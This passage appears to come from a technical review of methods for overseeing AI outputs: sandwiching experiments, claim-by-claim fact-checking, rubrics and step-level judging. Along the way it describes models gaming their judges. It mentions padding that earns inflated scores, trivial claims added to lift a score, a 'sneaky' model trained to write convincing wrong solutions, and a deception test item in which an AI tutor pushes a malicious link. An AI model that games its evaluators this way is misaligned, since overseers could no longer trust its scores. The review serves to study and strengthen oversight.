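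Small departures from this can create or hide an effect. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found two such departures in their own data. On one dataset, about seven people had judged each item unaided, but only about three had judged it with AI help. Votes by larger panels are more accurate, so unaided judging looked better than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers for formatting such as "1. TRUE", but less than 0.1% of the answers from people working on subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of splitting. They corrected both faults before publishing.

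The number of judgements needed in each arm of the comparison is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. To tell 70% from 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090 per arm, and telling 60% from 80% takes only about 80, so a small experiment like Ought's, with judges who each saw one piece, can detect only large effects.

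These figures apply to each kind of material separately. Four lengths and five subjects make 20 groups, and comparing both methods in all of them would take about 11,600 judgements. Most teams will have to choose in advance the few groups where they expect splitting to matter. Otherwise they will get results like the one for the longest group in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, where Kev-4B was right on four items out of nine, which is consistent with a true accuracy from about 14% to 79%.

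The formula also assumes independent judgements. If ten people judge each item and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 1,070 per arm. AI judges can be tested with fewer items, because the same model can judge each item with and without splitting and not remember the first attempt. If splitting corrects 15% of the verdicts and makes 5% wrong that were right, about 155 items are enough.

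### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is the usual way to study oversight of a more knowledgeable system. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and it was still only a proposal in 2022. In sandwiching, a model knows more about a task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. The non-experts stand in for future overseers, and the experts provide the correct answers that those overseers would lack.

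In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version that used published answer keys in place of experts. Five people worked on 100 multiple-choice exam questions and could chat with an AI assistant. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. The researchers left out one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided.

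| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Some participants decomposed exam questions on their own. They asked for separate facts before asking the whole question, or asked whether each option was true or false and restarted the conversation after each one. They reported that this helped, but the experiment had no comparison to confirm it. The participants also became overconfident. Their calibration error on exam questions doubled from 6 to 12 points, and when their combined vote was nearly certain, it was right only 81% of the time. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not.

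### Checking an answer one expects to be right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed the conversations from that experiment and offered a less favourable explanation for the exam results. Participants who got a question right had sent the model fewer messages than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average versus 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

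A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. If people guess among four options whenever they don't know, an unaided score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they accept the model's answer on the remaining 57%, and the model, with ordinary prompting, is right on 57.2% of those. They would then score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on the rest, which is generous. People may also send more messages when a question is hard, so the message counts don't prove the conversations were useless. On the story questions, which nobody could answer from memory, Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern.

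Their main experiment used 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This is a form of decomposition in which the model being evaluated chooses the pieces.

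The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them scored 73% and the others 74%, a difference well within chance, while accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was correct. People who find nothing wrong in the points they check will feel reassured, even if the error is in a point they didn't check. Experts who examined the research questions for the wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

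The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points, so research questions could still help by less than that. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, which makes the findings about wrong answers less certain. Even so, any test in which judges see a model's answer should include a third arm in which they just accept it. In a preliminary experiment, people who questioned GPT-3.5 freely scored 69%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answers.

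### Dividing questions between people and models

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that people and models make different mistakes, so together they could outperform either alone. Xu and colleagues tested it on 1,886 questions with more than 420 people. They first tried giving each whole question to either people or the model, whichever seemed more likely to be right. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 85 of the 952 test questions, but the rule relied on stated confidence and sent only nine of these to people.

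They then tried splitting the questions on which the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini divided each one into about nine subtasks, gave roughly a fifth of them to people, answered the rest itself and combined the answers.

| Kind of question | People, whole question | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 45% | 55% |
| Understanding long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Extremely hard specialist questions | 0% | 18% |
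| Reasoning puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Deception, three datasets | 57%, 17% and 100% | 0% on all three |

In one of the deception items, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the most important question was lost before work on the subtasks began. Splitting worked better for looking up facts because each link in a chain of facts is already a separate question.

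The whole table is based on only 122 questions, and the 18% is two correct answers. The 50% on graduate-level science may also be too high, because the correct option always came first and people chose the first option unusually often. The test also did not use the same judge in both arms. On the story questions, the model answered more than 99% of the subtasks itself, and the final score exactly matched its score alone.

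Shi and colleagues tried to fix the disappearing question by having the model state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered. Their study was much larger, with 3,957 items, 416 people and 35,613 judgements. Accuracy by majority vote rose from 62.5% to 64.5% when people worked through subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone, but rose by 11.5 points on the items it got right. The average went up because Gemini was right on about 63% of all items. This result is bad for oversight, because people could originally have corrected Gemini on 13.2% of all items but could do so on only about 8% after splitting.

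The likely reason is that people had little left to judge. On a dataset of cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left none blank. Shi and colleagues recruited separately for each condition and can't show that the assignment was random, so the groups may have differed. But a weaker group would probably have done worse on both kinds of item. Instead, the results for the two kinds moved in opposite directions, as they would if people were copying the model. Reporting only the overall figure would have made splitting look like a success.

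### After training against the judge

Training against a judge leaves behind the errors that the judge misses, even if it misses few. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad answers and a model tries 20 different ones, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The answers that training favours may have the same length, subject and difficulty as the old ones and so fall into the same groups, but the judge's measured accuracy on those groups would no longer apply.

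The closest evidence is Qwen2.5-72B's drop from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% when a stronger model wrote them. Nobody had trained the stronger model to please that judge, so the drop shows how far the range where a judge is reliable can move, but not how far training would move it. Chen and colleagues give an example of what training might encourage. A report of about 12,000 tokens on computational chemistry spent only a few sentences on the user's problem, yet the AI judge scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Padding that looks thorough is easy to produce, and a model rewarded by this judge would probably learn to produce more of it. Giving the judge written criteria doesn't remove the risk if padding can satisfy them.

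Developers can repeat the measurement during training, using fresh outputs and experts whose verdicts are never used to train the model. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 newly checked items per group each time, and as many in the original test. Developers can also look for the weakness before they train anything on the judge's verdicts. *FindTheFlaws* mentions earlier work in which researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write incorrect but convincing solutions. If a judge catches far fewer of these than of ordinary errors, that is a warning sign.

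## Splitting an answer into separate claims

Once developers know where a judge is weak, they can try giving it smaller pieces to evaluate. Researchers have studied this closely in fact-checking, where the pieces are single claims. A chatbot's answer to a factual question may contain fifty statements, and a judge giving one verdict on the whole answer can easily overlook a wrong date. Checking the claims one at a time also shows which are wrong.

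FActScore (Min et al., 2023) established the method. One language model writes a biography, and another splits it into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A judge checks each fact against Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, added a step where a model replaces pronouns and vague references in each claim. It also searches Google for evidence. According to Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a model writes five queries for each claim, refining them as it goes, and keeps the top three results for each query.

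SAFE also changed the scoring. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, point out that a plain percentage can flatter short answers, which make fewer claims. SAFE therefore sets a target number of facts, K. If P is the share of claims that have support and S is their number, recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 40, an answer with four claims, all correct, scores 18%, while the biography with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 95%.

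Most later systems extract the claims, rewrite each one so that it stands alone (decontextualisation), find evidence, judge each claim, and then score the whole answer.

### One paragraph through the pipeline

Suppose a removal firm asks a chatbot whether its 12-tonne lorries can use a certain bridge, and the chatbot answers:

> The Marsh Lane bridge closed in March 2024 after inspectors found cracks in its bearings. The council replaced them that summer. It reopened in September, but only to vehicles under 7.5 tonnes, because nobody has tested the new bearings under heavier loads.

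Suppose also that the answer is wrong about the reason for the weight limit. The real reason is rust in the deck, and the council will close the bridge again in January to repair it. A careless extractor might produce these claims:

- The Marsh Lane bridge closed in March 2024.
- Inspectors found cracks in its bearings.
- The council replaced them that summer.
- It reopened in September.
- Nobody has tested the new bearings under heavier loads.

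All five claims are true, so a judge who knew which bridge they were about would score the answer 100%. But "It reopened in September" doesn't specify the bridge or the year, so a search could return almost anything. Rewriting it as "The Marsh Lane bridge reopened in September 2024" fixes this.

The weight limit is still missing from the list of claims. If the chatbot had wrongly put the limit at 17.5 tonnes, the list and its score would be the same, and the firm would send its lorries to a bridge that can't take them. The claim has to say that the bridge reopened only to vehicles under 7.5 tonnes.

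Splitting the answer also removes the word "because". The bridge has a weight limit and nobody has tested the bearings, but the missing test is not the reason for the limit, so the firm might wait for a test that won't change it. A judge could catch this error only if the extractor wrote a claim about the cause.

No extractor can recover the closure in January, because the answer never mentions it. SAFE's target K doesn't help either, since it is based only on the number of facts, regardless of which ones the reader needs. Someone has to ask what a good answer would have included. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* took a step in this direction by having trained annotators write yes-or-no questions about what each of over 1,000 political claims stated and implied. But the annotators had a professional fact-checker's explanation of each claim, which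 the overseer of a new answer wouldn't have.

### Checking the extraction

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) looked for cases in which a judge was right about a whole text but wrong once it was split into claims, and classified the extraction errors. One example text says that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. The extracted claims cover the visas and the deportations but leave out the reason. Another text says, falsely, that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extractor wrote that the two men did *not* found them, so a judge would find every claim true and approve a false text.

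*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original text doesn't support, which would remove the invented denials about the World Bank. Discarding them would not restore the false claim they replaced, so developers also need to check for missing claims. The paper also found that the same biographies received different FActScores when different extractors were used, so scores are comparable only if the same extractor produced the claims.

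Metropolitansky and Larson test a claim extractor against three requirements. The source text should support the claims, the claims should cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim should keep the context that affects its verdict. To test the third requirement, a model rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, and the system then searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson compare their own extractor, Claimify, with three others on answers from Microsoft Copilot.

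| Extractor | Claims that the source supports | Checkable details covered | Verdicts that change with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

The last column is based on Google searches and adds up the two outcomes that Metropolitansky and Larson count as conflicting verdicts. Some of these conflicts are probably noise, because two searches can return different pages. But missing context can also cause errors that a reader wouldn't notice. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own. But if he was talking about electric vehicles, a search may find him opposing regulation of something else, and a judge will call the claim false.

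This may be why manual checks give more favourable results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one factual error and 13 claims (3.2%) that needed context to interpret. They checked whether a person could understand each claim, which is an easier test to pass than whether a search would lead to the right verdict.

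Claimify also extracts nothing from an ambiguous sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning, and labels the sentence as impossible to disambiguate. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" doesn't make clear whether both companies did both things. Claimify skips advice and opinion too, and about 37% of the sentences in the sample contained no factual claim. These omissions are sensible for fact-checking, but an overseer should record how much the extractor skips, because a model rewarded only for its extracted claims could put weak material in vague sentences and recommendations, where it wouldn't be evaluated.

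### How much context a claim must keep

Adding context can also go too far. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the claim gives only her name, a judge may accept evidence about a different Ann Jansson. Calling her "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but then a page about her that didn't give her birth date would fail to support the claim.

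Gunjal and Durrett therefore require a rewritten claim to keep the meaning it had in the original text. Among the versions that do, they prefer the one that the most documents would fully support, which they call a molecular fact. To write one, a model first decides whether the subject's name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would identify the subject, such as a profession or a place, and then adds that detail.

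They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it was based on evidence about the right person.

| Form of the claim | Average length | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |
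| Simple instruction to add context | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |

The simple instruction did best overall, but when Gunjal and Durrett examined 25 claims by hand, 56% of its rewrites contained unnecessary information, compared with 24% of the molecular facts. Excess detail makes errors harder to locate, since one wrong addition can make a claim false even when its main point is right. Even with molecular facts, the judge accepted about 61% of the unsupported claims. Namesakes are an unusually hard case, but in Ought's experiment with judges who each saw one piece, people also misread quotations because they lacked context.

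*TriQua* tries to avoid the choice between too little context and too much by storing a core claim with its qualifications attached as separate labelled parts. "France has a population of 64.5 million" becomes the core, with "2026" and "excluding overseas departments" attached. The judge sees everything together but marks which part is wrong, and each part is scored separately. If only the year is wrong, the statement gets two points out of three, whereas a system that treats it as one claim would give it zero.

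On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average. When Liu and colleagues scored each core and its qualifications as a single unit, the difference rose to between 9 and 10 points. Partial credit is useful for measuring how accurate a long answer is, but it can mislead someone who has to act on the answer. A claim about a bridge that gave the right name and date but the wrong weight limit would get most of the marks.

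### When splitting helps the judge

Hu and colleagues compared splitting a text into claims with judging it whole, using texts of different lengths. The judges were AlignScore and MiniCheck, two small models that compare a claim with a document, and GPT-4o-mini, a more general model. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good texts the judge accepts and the share of bad texts it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. FActScore's extractor produces many small claims, while VeriScore's keeps only verifiable ones.

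| Text and judge | Whole text | Split by FActScore | Split by VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims (34 tokens), AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT answers (67 tokens), MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |
| Bing Chat answers (352 tokens), MiniCheck | 52.2% | 50.7% | 56.9% |
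| Bing Chat answers, GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 49.6% | 54.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and hurt strong ones, and that it becomes more useful as texts get longer. The table supports these conclusions only loosely. On the longest answers, no method did much better than guessing. FActScore's extractor broke those answers into 58 claims on average. The share of good answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted fell from 84% to 17%, because errors accumulate when a system combines so many verdicts.

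They explain the results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a judge's accuracy on text of complexity k. The whole text has complexity k₀ and the pieces have a lower complexity k₁. Let e be the chance that a bad search spoils the verdict on the whole text, and E the chance that bad searches or bad splitting spoil the verdict after splitting. Then

accuracy on the whole text = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

accuracy after splitting = A(k₁) × (1 − E)

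Suppose e is 5% and E is 20%. If a weak judge's accuracy rises from 65% on whole texts to 85% on pieces, its overall accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, so splitting helps. If a strong judge's accuracy rises from 85% to 92%, its overall accuracy falls from 81% to 74%, so splitting hurts. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, so the formula shows how their results could arise but does not predict them.

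A more controlled experiment supports the idea. Single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers were combined into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and a model split each text into a fixed number of pieces. The scores below are F1, which is high only if the judge accepts most of the good texts and few of the bad ones.

| Sentences in the text | Not split | Best number of pieces | Nine pieces |
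|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 (two pieces) | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six) | 0.62 |

At every text length, scores were highest when the text was split into no more pieces than it had sentences. An earlier step had already isolated these sentences as separate claims, so they probably depended on one another less than ordinary sentences do. For ordinary text, the best number of pieces may be even lower.

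Better extraction recovers some of the loss. When GPT-4o checked FActScore's claims for errors and rewrote them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% on whole texts. In the example about French visas, the fix was to repeat the reason in both claims.

These models are old, but splitting still brings no general gain with newer ones. On short claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, scored 86.2% (F1) when it judged each claim whole and 85.9% with TriQua. A smaller model in the same family scored 87.6% on whole claims and 83.5% with TriQua. TriQua rejected more good claims because rejecting one part can lead to rejecting the whole claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) also found that splitting cost two to four times as much with GPT-4 and made almost no difference to its accuracy.

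One of the main reasons to split is that each piece can have its own search, but this doesn't apply when the judge uses evidence already supplied. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each piece had matching evidence. When every piece had the same evidence, chosen for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by nearly 7 points on another.

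The pieces also have to be relevant to the claim being judged. For claims involving numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting improved F1 by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made verdicts worse. In the later paper, some subquestions drew the judge's reasoning towards side issues. The judge could also try several lines of reasoning about the whole claim, which already provided most of what splitting was meant to add.

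### Fitting the claims to the judge

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, asked whether each judge has a claim size that suits it. They measured size as log₂ of the number of separate facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and a claim with four has size 2. When the judges were given retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident with one fact at a time, an older 7B Llama model with two, and a small model trained for fact-checking with four.

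They then trained a program to find the right size for claims. At each step, the program decides whether to split a claim in two. It earns a reward if the judge is more confident about the halves than about the whole. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false". They used confidence because nobody had labelled the new pieces as true or false, and because it had correlated closely with accuracy in their tests (0.88).

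Accuracy rose by about 12 points on average for claims of two or four facts from Perplexity, an AI search engine. For claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. On four-fact claims judged with retrieved evidence, the trained program produced the highest confidence of the five methods tested, but its accuracy was 65%, while the other four scored between 81% and 89%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the judge being too weak for these harder claims. The training also rewarded pieces on which the judge had high confidence, whether or not it was right. Training a splitter therefore carries the same risk as training a model against a judge, and developers need correct labels to detect the problem.

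### True claims that give a false account

An overseer who checks claims separately can approve a misleading text even when every claim is extracted and judged correctly. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who left her violent partner, Mike, and later went out with another man, John. A summary that puts the evening with John before the violence makes it look as though Amy provoked Mike, although every event in the summary took place.

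They built 1,303 test cases of this kind from summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, shuffled them and wrote a new summary in the false order. It added one event at a time and was told that each happened after the one before. Shuffling more of the events made the false summary easier to detect.

The test measured how often a method scored a true summary above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore managed 50.5%, as expected, because both summaries yield much the same list of claims. Methods that check whole sentences reached at most 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% by reading the whole summary, and a newer model would probably do better. A better judge wouldn't help FActScore, because splitting a summary into claims removes the order of events before any judge sees the claims.

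Their repair, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events:

DoveScore = α × S₁ × S₂ + (1 − α) × S₃

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, S₁ is the share of events that are correct, and S₃ is the share of other descriptions that are correct. S₂ is 1 if the correct events are in the right order and falls towards 0 as more pairs of them are out of order.

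DoveScore reached 65.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, only a point more than the same model reading the whole summary. So it recovered what splitting had lost but added little more. It also gives every reversed pair the same weight. Suppose a text contains five events and five descriptions, all correct, but one of the ten pairs of events is in the wrong order. S₂ is 0.9 and the text scores 95%, even if that reversal shifts the blame for an assault. The formula also doesn't check stated causes or omissions, so it would miss both faults in the answer about the bridge.

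### Choosing the size of a claim

A reasonable starting point is one claim per sentence, with its dates, conditions and reasons attached. Developers can then split a claim further when its parts need different evidence. They should test two or three claim sizes, including the whole output, on texts with known verdicts, using the judge they intend to deploy.

Claims are probably too small if restoring their context often changes the verdict, or if the supporting evidence is about another person or event. Other signs are that the judge rejects more good answers as the number of claims grows, and that some claims are trivial. If an answer has eight correct claims out of ten, adding ten statements such as "The bridge exists" raises its score from 80% to 90% without improving the answer, and a model in training could learn to add them.

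When claims are too large, judges accept them on partial evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly when its extractor left complex statements whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against a third. Judges can also miss hidden assumptions. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) gives the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A judge may look for the film without asking whether there was an Oscar that year. The first ceremony was in 1929, so a separate question about the award would expose the mistake.

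Checking claims separately will miss some faults, whatever the size of the claims. At least one judge should therefore read the whole answer alongside the user's question, looking for a misleading order, an unsupported "because" and important omissions. For the removal firm, that judge would need to search for news about the bridge as well as evidence for the chatbot's claims.

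## Grading by criteria and by reasoning steps

Checking an answer's claims shows whether they are true, but not whether a program works or an argument supports its conclusion. Developers can break those judgements into smaller ones in two ways. One is a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a judge marks as met or not met. With the other, process supervision, a judge evaluates each step of the work as well as the result.

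### Writing and scoring a rubric

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers worked with one author of each paper to write a rubric in the form of a tree. A broad requirement at the top, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, is divided into narrower ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took several weeks to write, and together they contain 8,316 of these narrowest requirements.

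A check can cover whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. An AI judge reads the paper, the whole rubric and up to ten relevant files, and marks each check pass or fail. It therefore has far more context than a judge who sees one claim. Each requirement has a weight relative to its neighbours, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

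Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes a model forget less (weight 3) and that it takes no extra time (weight 1).

| Branch | Check | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less forgetting | The code implements the method | 1 | Pass |
| Less forgetting | The script trains and tests both models | 1 | Pass |
| Less forgetting | The scores show less forgetting | 2 | Fail |
| No extra time | The logs show similar running times | 1 | Pass |

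The forgetting branch scores (1 + 1) / 4 = 50% and the time branch scores 100%, so the attempt scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%, even though it doesn't reproduce the paper's main finding. Starace and colleagues wanted partial credit because they were measuring gradual progress, but someone deciding whether to rely on the work shouldn't read 62.5% as "mostly right".

The kind of check also affects the score. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% when the judge only read its code, but 24.4% when the code also had to run and produce matching results.

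The best affordable judge, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, compared with 0.49 for random marking. It cost about $66 per attempt.

### Judging each step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A judge who looks only at the answer will approve it, and training a model on that verdict would encourage the model to cross out digits. If the judge read the working, they would reject the step.

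Uesato, Kushman and colleagues studied this in 2022 with school maths problems. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their methods cut the share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. The model estimates the chance that each step is right and multiplies these chances to score the solution. When it chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, against 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. But multiplying penalises longer solutions. A solution with 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right,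 scores only 67%.

Human verdicts on steps are expensive, so researchers looked for automatic ones. A common method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. This brings back part of the original problem, because every continuation from the crossed-out sixes will reach 1/4, and the method would label that step as good. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) describes later work that adds AI judges to read the steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions another remedy, rubrics that deduct marks for spurious steps in mathematics.

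Caldwell and colleagues judged the steps of an AI agent carrying out a penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer network to find its weaknesses. Such an agent can reach its goal of taking over the network but attack an account it should have left alone in the process. Their rubric therefore covers what the agent achieved, how discreetly it worked and how thorough it was. The judge searches logs that average 138 actions.

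The best judge overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched human experts with an F1 of 0.83. It scored 0.86 on criteria about what the agent achieved but only 0.50 on those about discretion, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 on achievement and 0.88 on discretion. These figures are rough because they come from only three logs, but they suggest that the best judge overall can be a poor choice for one kind of criterion.

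Some judges did badly at confirming that something had *not* happened. They looked at a few actions, didn't see the forbidden account, and passed the agent without reading the other hundred or so. Another judge, which had to check that the agent didn't repeat network scans, failed it for scanning too little. A separate item already covered thoroughness, so the agent lost marks twice. More specific wording fixed this.

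### Do criteria bring judges closer to experts?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with and without a rubric for each medical question. They took answers that practitioners had approved and made a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with the rubric, and small judges improved most.

The experiment shows that it helps to tell a judge what to look for, but not that it helps to grade each item separately, because the judge read all the criteria and gave a single grade. Rubrics also helped more when the model writing them had seen a reference answer, so part of the benefit came from information about the right answer.

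*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result on RewardBench, which tests how often a method picks the better of two answers. Scoring by checklist picked the better answer on 80.7% of difficult chat questions, 88.5% of reasoning questions and 71.4% of safety questions. Skywork, a reward model trained for this kind of comparison, scored 89.9%, 98.1% and 93.0%.

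AI judges can agree closely with humans on single rubric items. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), an AI judge gave the same score as psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Where they differed, the judge had most often given full marks to something the psychologists considered half done. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of marking students' answers, an AI model could replace one human marker on 91 of 103 criteria without lowering the markers' agreement. The best model varied between tasks, and the paper still recommends human review.

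But agreement on individual items doesn't guarantee agreement on the whole output, because the items may not cover what experts care about. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge agreed with most experts about which of two outputs was better overall 75.3% of the time. The judges were stricter than the experts on single items, the opposite of the error in *Agent-ValueBench*. Developers therefore can't correct for judges' errors by assuming they always go in the same direction.

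Agreement among AI judges is not a reliable sign that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human verdicts as a guide made AI judges more consistent with one another but no closer to people. In the earlier work it reviews, adding examples or context and calling the judge separately for each criterion tended to help, while more complicated rubrics made agreement worse. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixed the interpretation of each criterion in advance, required supporting evidence from the text and adjusted the scores to the scale people used. Agreement with human scores improved in most but not all of its tests.

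### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues also used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. They tested the trained models on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
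| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall grade. Across the study, this method did better than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights. Labeling some criteria as more important than others didn't help. In a related test, the model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

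HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well on the test even if its answers were no better. Gains of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers, suggest that some of the improvement was real.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared a checklist with an overall grade more closely. They had models of different sizes answer each request, then asked a larger model to list every way such answers could fail. Each item became a weighted yes-or-no question. The same large model then scored pairs of answers with or without the checklist, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

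| Test | Before training | Overall grade | Checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 69.5% |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1% | 76.1% | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| Arena-Hard (wins against GPT-4) | 51.3% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| AlpacaEval (wins against GPT-4) | 33.5% | 28.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% |

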